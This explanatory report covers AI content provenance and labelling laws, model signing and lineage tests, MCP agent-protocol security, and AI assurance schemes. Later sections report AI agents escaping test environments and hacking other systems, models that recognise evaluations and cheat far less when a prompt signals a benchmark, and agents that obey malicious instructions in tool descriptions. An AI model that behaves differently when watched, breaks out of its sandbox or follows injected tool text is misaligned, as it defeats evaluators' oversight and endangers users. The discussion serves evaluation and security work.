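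Test uploads are an easy case because nobody has tried to hide anything. The same researchers also collected 10,722 public posts, using AI-related terms and keywords such as "war" and "flood", and examined 500 by eye. Among posts found through the political and public-safety keywords, they identified 43 deepfakes, or realistic fabrications that viewers could mistake for genuine content. Only 14 (33%) had a platform label. Some of the other 29 may have had no marks for the platforms to detect, since a creator who wants to deceive people can remove them before uploading.

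### The missing gatekeeper

A publisher who strips the credential from a picture faces no penalty, because the picture looks the same without it and readers don't know that anything is missing. By contrast, a website that loses its certificate loses visitors, because browsers warn people away.

A publisher that doesn't sign its content may give up a small gain in trust. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed people previews of news articles with and without provenance details, and found that the details increased trust in the news source. A newspaper therefore has a reason to sign its pictures even if no competitor does, but a platform that mostly hosts other people's posts has little reason to do so.

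techyes (2026), covering Google's May developer conference, suggests that checks built into the browser could show the marks when platforms don't. A browser can show a valid credential when it finds one, but warning about missing credentials isn't practical yet. At IPTC's rate, the warning would appear on 998 out of 1,000 pictures. Chrome had the same problem with unencrypted pages and waited until most sites had switched to encryption before warning users about them.

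In narrower settings, gatekeepers such as courts, insurers and picture desks can already reject an unsigned photograph and ask for another. Nguyen recommends credentials for AI-generated content in legal proceedings, financial disclosures and political advertising. This seems more achievable than persuading every platform to adopt them.

The adoption model from the first section needs one more term for a platform. Let x be the share of AI-made uploads that arrive with a readable mark. The benefit of a labelling system, v·x, grows with x because there is more for it to label. But labels can put people off. Billo cites experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which emotional posts labelled as AI-generated drew about 46 points less emotional engagement than identical posts labelled as human-made. Call the platform's loss e·x. Labelling then pays when

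b + (v − e)·x + p > c

With invented values of b = 5, v = 60, e = 40 and c = 30, the tipping point is (25 − p)/20.

| Expected penalty p | Labelling pays when x is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never: x would have to exceed 125% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | No minimum |

In the first row, the platform would not label content even if AI companies marked all of their output. The result depends heavily on e, which nobody has measured for a whole platform. If viewers put off by one post scroll to the next, only the creator loses. With e = 0, labelling is worthwhile for the platform once 42% of AI uploads carry marks, even without a penalty.

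Platforms have less reason to preserve the credential than to show a label, because most of the benefit goes to the next platform that receives the file. For the platform that preserves it, b and v are both close to zero, so unless the cost is trivial, only the penalty gives it enough reason to do so.

### Three laws

China, the European Union and California now require AI companies to mark their output. They differ most in what they ask of platforms.

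| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026; amended 30 September 2026 |
| Hidden mark | Provider's name or code and a content number, in metadata | Machine-readable mark, as robust as is technically feasible | Provider, system, version, time and a unique identifier; extraordinarily difficult to remove |
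| Visible label | Output that could mislead the public | Deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest | None required |
| Covers text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Platforms | Must look for marks and label posts | Labelling expected but not strictly required | Must show marks and not knowingly strip them, from 2027 under the law as passed in 2025 |

Platforms have the most duties under China's rules. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must label it as AI-generated. If the metadata doesn't but the user declares AI use, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform only detects signs of AI, it must label the file as "suspected" AI-generated content. The platform must also add its own name or code to the metadata. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies the format. According to Billo, the Cyberspace Administration of China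 took its first public action over missing labels in April 2026.

The EU's AI Act makes companies that provide AI systems responsible for marking AI-made content. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how to comply and says that enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow it. The code asks for both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026) argues that only C2PA fits the description of the metadata, although the code doesn't name it. IPTC promotes C2PA, but there is no other obvious candidate in wide use.

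The common technical standard was still unfinished when the EU's final deadline passed on 2 December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). A different law, the Digital Services Act, covers platforms and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way a very large platform can reduce risks to society. A platform can argue that it has chosen other measures, so its expected penalty for leaving a deepfake unlabelled is hard to estimate.

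California passed its law in 2024 and later moved the start date from January to August 2026 to match the EU's. The law required AI companies to offer a free detection tool. Ten days after the law took effect, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors. The September amendment replaced this requirement with a narrower one. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), companies must now offer a tool to verify their own disclosures, and may use one from a third party. The amendment also extended the law to small AI companies by removing a threshold of one million monthly users.

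California's rule against stripping marks addresses the lack of a penalty for doing so. It also favours shared standards, because it protects provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications. If California enforces it, large platforms may find it easier to keep credentials everywhere than to work out which users are in California.

No single technical standard satisfies all three laws, but a single picture can comply with all of them. C2PA metadata with a watermark could plausibly meet the European and Californian rules for images, audio and video. Text needs a different method because C2PA can't embed a credential in plain text. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that in August Anthropic set out its plans for marking Claude's text.

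China requires its own metadata fields. A generator can write them into the file and then add a C2PA signature, much as some Chinese websites install both a Chinese and an international certificate. Adding the Chinese fields after signing would normally break the hard binding. A Chinese platform that adds its own code would break it too, unless the platform signs a new credential. The Chinese standard allows a signature but doesn't require one, so a forger could add an "AI-generated" mark to a genuine video to discredit it.

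### Privacy, false confidence and unmarked content

A record of who made a picture or video can endanger that person. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary maker wants to anonymously give reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing. She hasn't used AI, but her distributors require C2PA-enabled software. The software asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it, so the footage might reveal who she is.

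C2PA's designers reply that signing is optional and that software can redact sensitive details. The World Privacy Forum objects that the products people use could override these protections. The documentary maker's case supports the objection, since her distributors had made the choice for her. A stronger gatekeeper would increase adoption but make signing less voluntary. California's amended law generally bars verification tools from revealing personal information found in a file, but people could still read the metadata with other software.

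Viewers may also trust a credential too much, as they did the browser padlock. For example, a camera will correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the specifications, distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents the world. C2PA agrees that its credentials don't judge truth and presents them as one aid alongside fact-checking and forensic analysis. This disclaimer answers the criticism of the designers, but ordinary viewers won't see it because they won't read the specification.

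The hardest objection is that some AI-made content carries no mark. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out that provenance fails when people run open-source tools on their own computers, where they can switch the marking off. Viewers who are used to labels may even mistake an unlabelled fake for a real picture. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a missing mark can count as evidence only if people mark genuine content as well.

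Some C2PA users are starting to sign real footage so that others can tell it from fakes. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, describes this reversal through the experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster. The British government began trialling credentials on some of its own content in October 2026, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. The incentives are better than for AI labels, which forgers gain by removing, because broadcasters benefit from keeping marks that identify footage as their own, provided that the platforms carrying the footage keep them too.

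## Signed AI models and agent protocols since 2021

AI developers can sign their models as well as the pictures those models make. Signatures are most useful for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so anyone can download, adapt and run the model.

Suppose an insurance company wants to run a downloadable AI model on its own servers to answer customers' emails. An employee finds one under a well-known developer's name on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The download contains thirty large files of weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. HTTPS stops anyone from altering the files in transit, but an impostor may have uploaded them, or an intruder may have changed them on the site.

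### Signing a model

Google (2023) proposed protecting models with tools that already existed for ordinary software. One was Sigstore, a free signing service that started in 2021. Version 1.0 of a program for signing models came out in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced. Two months later Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, described a common format for the signatures. It works like this:

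1. The developer's software computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of every file in the folder.
2. The software lists the files with their hashes and signs the list. One signature covers the whole folder and sits in a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model.
3. A developer who uses Sigstore logs in with an existing account. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a new key and expires within minutes. It also records the signature in a public log, much like the logs for web certificates.
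4. Before loading the model, the insurer's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature. The insurer has to tell the software which account should have signed.

A browser doesn't need that last instruction, because the user types the domain name and the browser maker chooses the CAs. OMS has no shared root store. It accepts Sigstore, a company's private certificates, self-signed certificates, and bare keys. This makes signing easy to adopt, but an impostor can sign a model too, so the insurer has to find out separately which key or account belongs to the developer.

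There is little evidence of adoption. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that NVIDIA's NGC model catalogue is adopting it. No large site seems to refuse unsigned models. Signing takes one command, so the cost c in the adoption model is small. But the penalty p for not signing is zero, and developers gain little by signing because an unsigned model runs just as well. The programs that load models could act as gatekeepers by rejecting unsigned files. For now they would reject nearly every model, just as Chrome would have rejected most of the web if it had blocked unencrypted pages in 2014.

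### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever controls a particular key or account signed exactly these files. Much of what a buyer wants to know lies outside that:

| The insurer's question | Does a valid signature answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the named developer release these files? | Yes, if the insurer knows the developer's key or account |
| Has anyone changed them since? | Yes |
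| What data did the developer train the model on? | No |
| Did someone train hidden behaviour into it? | No |
| Did the developer copy another company's model? | No |
| Is an online service really running this model? | No |

Developers may later be able to attach signed statements about training data. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add such details to the format with the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that published its own paper on the subject, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). But the signature would show only that the developer made the statement. The last row of the table covers a separate gap, which Sharif notes in a draft proposal for an internet standard: no system in production ties each answer to a particular version of a model.

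A developer's signature also doesn't cover adapted versions of its model. If the insurer trains the model further on its own letters, the weights and their hashes change, so the signature no longer matches. The insurer can sign the new files and name the original model, but it can also leave the name out. Adapted models are very common. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* counts more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

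### Chinese models in American products

Some American politicians now want to know where adapted models end up. On 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report. They warned that companies can download a Chinese model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

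IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the answers three companies gave the committees. Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of the models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so their spending records are a poor measure of how much they use the models.

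Anysphere's case is the most relevant to provenance. The company, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the committees, the public learned this only after an outside developer worked it out. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Cursor's technical report names the Chinese model. Cursor's customers would have learned nothing from a Moonshot signature, because they use the model over the internet and never receive its files.

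*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's twelve recommendations, including a provenance standard, an "AI bill of materials" that would name the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The ban would make the government a gatekeeper for its suppliers. It would also give a supplier that uses a Chinese model a good reason to leave it off the bill of materials, so the government would need a way to check what suppliers declare.

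Cursor, its owner SpaceX and DoorDash did not answer CNBC's request for comment, and Airbnb declined, according to Constantin. Anysphere had told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". In July, DoorDash and SpaceX had signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that open weights cut costs, keep customers from depending on a single supplier and let outsiders find flaws. The signatories accept that modified versions are hard to trace but oppose a ban. The letter doesn't mention Chinese models, so it defends their use only indirectly.

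The heads of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and the AI startup Lindy have publicly recommended Chinese models to save money, according to a press report reposted on Slashdot. The Chinese newspaper Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quoted industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

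The committee chairs compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to replace. DoorDash's answers only partly support the comparison. It told investigators that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer later changes the terms for newer versions. According to IANS, the committees accept that user data is much less likely to reach China when a company hosts the model on American servers. Their argument about tracing is stronger, because Composer 2 had a different name from the model underneath it, which made that model harder to spot than a Huawei radio on a mast.

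### Testing where a model came from

Researchers have developed tests that look for a model's ancestry in its behaviour. The pattern they look for is called a fingerprint, and unlike a file's hash, it has to survive changes to the weights. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) requires the fingerprint to appear in every model derived from the original and in no model trained independently.

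In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) test whether one model derives from another by checking whether it repeats the original's mistakes. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they keep 40 that the original model gets wrong. For each one, the original must confidently give the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model must rarely give that answer. They then put the 40 questions to the suspect model and count how often it gives the original's wrong answer. In one example, a derived model matched on 39 of the 40 questions and an unrelated one on 10.

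Zhang and colleagues tested this on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. They set the threshold so that 1% of the unrelated pairs would cause a false alarm. Stemma then detected 87.8% of the related pairs, while four older methods detected between 7% and 19%. The gap is partly due to the test setup, in which the original and suspect models often received their questions in different formats. When both received plain text, the best older method detected 81.6% and Stemma detected 89.8%.

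Even a 1% false alarm rate matters a great deal when most of the models screened don't descend from the suspected source. For example, an investigator might screen 10,000 models for descent from one Chinese original when only 100 of them do descend from it.

| | Descended from the original | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Models screened | 100 | 9,900 |
| Models the test flags | 88 | 99 |

More than half of the 187 flagged models would be flagged wrongly. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the test as the only basis for an accusation. They also did not check whether a supplier could evade it, for instance by retraining a model to answer the public question set differently.

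*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers much stronger proof of a model's origin, but in a narrower set of cases. A language model predicts text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. If a developer shuffled its training data at random, an unrelated model should not predict the later passages any better than the earlier ones. The test therefore measures how well the suspect model predicts a sample of the passages and checks whether its predictions improve with a passage's place in the original training order.

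The researchers applied this test to more than 40 adapted versions of two families of open models. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing such a strong correlation in an unrelated model was around one in 100 million or less. But the test needs the training order, which usually only the developer has. Moonshot could use it to show that someone had built on Kimi, but a House committee or one of Cursor's customers would need Moonshot's help to run it.

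Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that two models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant, which is a serious problem for tests that compare answers. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by including three groups of Qwen models with similar designs but different origins. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some methods pick the most similar model from a list of candidates. These methods will name a model even if the true ancestor isn't on the list.

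### A register of the most advanced models

A government could instead require developers to declare their models. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) sets out a plan for a national register, which Hadfield first proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in July 2023. To deploy one of the most advanced models in a country, a developer would have to tell the government the model's size, the data and computing power used to train it, how it was tested, and its known capabilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test, and the government would keep the information confidential.

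Commercial buyers would enforce the register. A company that used an unregistered model would face a penalty, much as an employer does for not checking that a new worker may legally work in the country. If the government learned of a serious danger, it could suspend a model's registration, and buyers would have to stop using that model. Hadfield suggests that software might check the registration each time a customer's program calls the model.

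This would supply the penalty that model signing lacks, but it depends on a law, and the United States has no such register. China already requires registration for algorithms and chatbots. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says the current American programme for reviewing advanced models is voluntary and apparently leaves out open-weight ones.

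Foreign open-weight models would be hard to register. Alibaba earns nothing from Airbnb's use of Qwen, so it would have little reason to disclose its training data to the American government. Airbnb could not disclose the data itself, because it doesn't know what the data was. If Alibaba refused to register, Airbnb would have to give up the model, and the register would work much like a ban. Suspending a registration would not delete downloaded copies, so it would stop only companies that obey the law or expect to get caught.

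### A protocol that spread without a treaty

Model signing has spread slowly, but the protocols that connect AI agents to other software have spread very fast. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools, for example by reading a calendar and then booking a train. Each combination of agent and tool used to need its own integration, so connecting 10 agents to 1,000 tools could take 10,000 integrations. With a shared protocol, each agent and each tool needs to support it only once, for a total of 1,010 implementations.

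Anthropic released the leading protocol of this kind, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. Its competitor OpenAI began supporting it the following March. By February 2026 there were over 70,000 potential MCP servers, small programs that offer tools to agents. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers. The comparison overstates how much faster MCP has spread, because an MCP server takes far less effort to set up than a computer network did in the 1970s, but reaching that number in 15 months is still remarkable.

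No treaty or law required companies to adopt MCP, and no gatekeeper excluded those that didn't. The protocol met the conditions that Thaler and Aboba found in successful internet protocols. A company that built an MCP server could use it immediately with its own agent, the software was free, and each new tool made the protocol more valuable to everyone else.

### Security as an afterthought

Those incentives did much less for security. MCP's first version had no standard way for a server to check what an agent was allowed to do. The designers added one in March 2025 as an optional feature, but it relied on a method of registering agents that many server developers lacked the expertise to set up correctly. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, which Bucknall and colleagues cite, 96.6% of the tested servers had a flaw in this registration step. The study tested only servers with the optional feature,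 so the figure doesn't describe all 70,000.

In November 2025 the designers adopted a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing servers would still work. A similar conflict arose in April 2026, when the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits passed certain start-up instructions to the computer without checking them. One proposed remedy, starting only verified servers, would have required changes to every existing server of that type and to the programs that launch them. Anthropic replied that the protocol's design relies on these instructions coming from a trusted source, and that developers who build on it are responsible for safeguards.

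Anthropic's position is a reasonable description of how the protocol works, but it leaves security to thousands of developers, some of whom will handle it badly. Changing that approach also gets harder with every new server, which is why encrypting the web took two decades. Bucknall and colleagues say they have not shown that MCP already has a security deficit of this kind, only that the conditions for one exist. They add that many attacks exploit the agents themselves, which can follow malicious instructions in a tool's description. A more secure protocol would reduce that problem but not remove it.

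### Who controls the protocol

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Most of the power in the foundation belongs to its eight top-tier members, the maximum its charter allows: Amazon's cloud business AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each of the eight appoints one member of the governing board, the next tier shares a single seat, and the lower tiers have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter. Two lead maintainers, appointed for life, make the final decisions on MCP itself.

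The IETF fills many of its senior posts through a committee of ten contributors chosen at random, and contributors can petition to remove a leader. Critics say large companies dominate the IETF anyway, because they can pay staff to take part full time. Bucknall and colleagues found no abuse of power at the foundation, and accept that a small group might improve security faster. Browser makers did so with certificates. But they were mostly policing other companies, whereas several of the foundation's leading members sell the agents that stricter rules would constrain.

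All eight are American companies. Other bodies are also working on standards. NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026, partly to "cement" American dominance of the technology, and has supported work on how agents prove their identity. The ITU, the United Nations agency behind X.509, has begun developing standards for agents, and so has the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Chinese government. These efforts may produce useful rules on identity and security, but, like OSI, they have to compete with a working alternative that already has users.

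### Free scanning, warnings and procurement

Bucknall and colleagues suggest three measures modelled on the spread of HTTPS. A free service could automatically scan and certify MCP servers, much as Let's Encrypt issues certificates to websites. The official software development kits could warn users by default when an agent connects to an unverified server. Large companies and government agencies could require verification for the servers they depend on.

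Scanning is the least like its web counterpart. Let's Encrypt only has to check who controls a domain, while a scanner has to judge what a program will do. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for sending email that behaved properly for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' messages to an outsider. A signature check would have passed the harmful version too, because the same publisher released it. Scanning would have to cover every update, and a patient attacker would still get some harmful ones past it. But it could catch common mistakes cheaply, perhaps including many of the registration flaws in Zhou's study.

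Default warnings would be premature today because almost every connection would trigger one. An agent working overnight would also have nobody to warn, so its software would have to refuse the connection or stop and wait. Either would be a harsher penalty than a browser warning, and companies competing to sell agents that finish their tasks would be reluctant to impose it first.

Procurement looks the most promising of the three. A website has to accept whatever browser its visitors use, but a bank can limit its own agents to a list of approved servers and benefit even if nobody else does. In the adoption model, b is large for such buyers from the start. The requirement may not spread beyond banks and government agencies, just as encryption was limited to checkout pages for years, but a compromised agent could do a lot of damage there. Even these buyers need security features they can require,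 and Bucknall and colleagues note that the specification still lacks many of the features a server would have to prove it has.

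## Evaluation standards and paid assurance for AI since 2023

A bank that limits its agents to approved software still has to decide which AI systems behave well enough to approve. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2018) proposed that suppliers give customers a standard document for every AI service, covering its purpose, performance, safety, security and history. They modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that a product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. A supplier could add results to a FactSheet but never remove any, and every change to the service would need a new version.

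Arnold and colleagues compared FactSheets to digital certification, which they credited with making online banking possible. They expected FactSheets to spread through customer demand and peer pressure, as Energy Star labels for efficient appliances had, with outside certification probably following only for the riskiest uses. The comparison to digital certification was generous, because suppliers vouch for themselves in a FactSheet, whereas a certificate authority vouches for a website, and nobody turned away suppliers without a FactSheet. Disclosure did spread, though. Leading developers now publish long "system cards" with new models, but they choose most of the tests themselves.

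Governments started doing their own testing in 2023. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) that November, and the United States announced an institute within NIST the same month. Japan, Singapore and South Korea followed in 2024, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* notes that Canada did too. AISI studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years. Neither the British nor the American institute can block a release, and both depend largely on developers agreeing to give them access.

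### From a test to a certificate

An electric kettle shows how testing normally leads to a certificate.

1. A test measures something, such as how hot the handle gets.
2. A standard fixes how to run the test and how hot the handle may be.
3. A checker, such as a laboratory, applies the standard. An accreditation body has already confirmed that the laboratory is competent and independent.
4. The checker issues a certificate, and shops refuse kettles that don't have one.

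AI has plenty of tests and a growing number of standards, but few schemes connect all four steps.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who does the checking | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Accredited certification bodies | A certificate |
| EU harmonised standards | High-risk AI systems and their makers' quality controls | Usually the maker, sometimes an outside body | A declaration of conformity |
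| NIST's risk management framework | How an organisation handles AI risks | Nobody in particular | Voluntary guidance |
| Government institutes | What a model can do and how it behaves | Government researchers | Findings for developers and, in part, the public |
| MLCommons' AILuminate | A model's answers to hazardous prompts | MLCommons, an engineering consortium | One of five grades |
| China's filing system | A public AI service's training data and answers | The provider, then regulators | Permission to offer the service |

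The institutes work mainly on the first step. In November 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States formed an international network, whose members test the same models together to find out why their results differ. AISI also agreed to work with Australia's institute and with Germany in May and June 2026. These agreements cover shared research and methods but, unlike the Chicago Convention for aircraft, they don't oblige one country to accept a model because another has tested it.

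The EU's standards belong to the second step, but they are late. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, partly because the standards weren't ready. The makers of most of these systems will assess their own compliance and sign a declaration, so the EU is close to making a version of IBM's idea compulsory.

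China's system comes closest to a complete chain. A company must file with the regulator before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Technical guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks and calls for a test of at least 1,000 questions, drawn from a bank of 2,000 or more. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In separate samples, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. More than 700 services had completed the process by the end of 2025. Companies have a strong reason to pass because the regulator can keep a service off the market. However, the test also covers political content that the government wants suppressed.

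### Certifying a company and testing a model

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard requires an organisation to assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks, keep records and correct problems. Auditors interview staff and read documents, and they can certify the organisation without testing a model.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans, and its rules require a doctor to review each new version. A management auditor checks that the reviews took place, while a model test measures how many tumours the software misses. If the doctor reviewed a version carefully but judged it poorly, the company could pass the audit with software that misses far too many tumours.

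Anthropic received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and has since disclosed that some of its AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The auditors may still have done their job well, because the certificate does not guarantee that such incidents won't happen. A customer who treats it as proof that the models are safe is repeating the mistake of web users who took the browser padlock as proof that a site was trustworthy.

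*Closing the AI Trust Gap* compared ten schemes, including ISO/IEC 42001, and found that they governed process well but that none required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it affects. Six gave buyers no usable signal, three gave a partial one, and only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, gave a strong one. Requiring proof of benefit may be asking too much of a safety certificate, since product safety certifiers don't normally assess benefit. The finding about signals matters for adoption because buyers who can't tell systems apart can't reward the better ones.

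There is still a good case for checking processes. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends certifying a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring, because a test result describes one model at one moment. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote it in July 2026, after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body that would test advanced models for up to thirty days before release. However, good processes are only indirect evidence of good behaviour. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) calls for assessors to examine both processes and behaviour, and accepts that proving a causal link between them would take long studies across many fields.

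### Why a model test is hard to standardise

Two browsers that check the same certificate against the same root store should reach the same answer, but laboratories that test the same AI model may not. Their results can change with the wording of the prompt, the tools and time the model is given, and chance.

Even if a model's failures are random, showing that they are rare takes many tests. If the model fails each test at random with probability p, the probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs this probability to be below 5%, which takes roughly 3/p passes in a row.

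| Failure rate to rule out | Clean results needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

Those results apply to one setup. A tester who wanted separate assurance at the 1-in-1,000 level for every combination of ten prompt styles, five languages and four tool sets would need 3,000 clean results for each of the 200 combinations, or 600,000 in total. Computers can run that many tests, but a person or another model has to judge the answers.

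Agents are even harder to evaluate because errors accumulate over many steps. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without an error only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, said in an interview for Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that outside auditors often have to test an agent's components separately and then judge whether the whole is probably safe. Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI, so it has an interest in showing that the field needs help, but the technical difficulty Brown describes is real.

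The right test also depends on who uses the system. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom about a carmaker that worried its AI navigation assistant would distract drivers. No existing benchmark measured that, so her company had to help invent a test. She said she defines good performance with the client in every engagement. This probably gives the carmaker a better test, but other carmakers can't compare their results with its results.

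A standard test also has to stay partly secret, because developers who know the questions can train a model to answer them. MLCommons therefore keeps one set of prompts hidden and publishes another for practice. As a result, outsiders can't inspect all the questions behind a grade, whereas anyone can read the rules for checking a web certificate.

Developers update models after they have been evaluated, and some updates change behaviour a great deal. Repeating a serious evaluation for each update could take weeks, unlike renewing a web certificate.

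### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an aircraft, an AI model may behave better if it suspects that someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance when it has a chance to deceive them.

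A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure how often models acted on it, using tools that read a model's internal states. A separate AI judge then decided whether awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the judge found this influence in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. This objection is fair because a model that suspects a test could become more careful or simply more talkative.

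*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that suggests how large the effect can be. Two Claude models were given a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line describing the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
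|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If a certificate required a cheating rate under 10%, Fable 5.2 would pass or fail depending on whether one sentence signalling a test was included. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one artificial environment. But it suggests that a future standard could usefully require evaluators to run the same tasks with and without signs of a test and report the gap. That gap might still understate the problem, because a model may recognise the test without the extra sentence. More trials won't help, since even 600,000 clean results from a model that detects it is being watched are weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

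### Will the market demand assurance?

Nguyen argues in *Assuring Intelligence* that AI assurance can spread commercially, much as American aviation standards did on his account. The argument has four steps:

1. Large buyers can't judge AI systems themselves, so they will demand independent evidence and drop vendors that can't supply it.
2. Insurers will build the same evidence into their prices and conditions.
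3. Allied countries will adopt a credible American framework because they trust it, and each new adopter will make it more valuable.
4. The first credible framework will become hard to displace, because purchasing decisions over the next three years will create dependencies that last a generation.

The best precedent for the first step is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* describes how large companies began to require SOC 2 reports from their suppliers, and adoption spread along supply chains without a law requiring it. Something similar may be starting with ISO/IEC 42001. Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft hold certificates, and Microsoft accepts them as evidence from some of its own AI suppliers. But both standards examine how a company works, so their adoption is weak evidence that buyers will pay for testing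 models, which is much harder.

Nguyen also points to OpenClaw, a freely available agent that spread quickly in January 2026. Researchers soon found serious vulnerabilities and more than 230 malicious add-ons in its official registry, and some companies banned it. This shows that buyers will reject software they know to be dangerous, even without a certification scheme, but many people had installed OpenClaw before anyone checked it.

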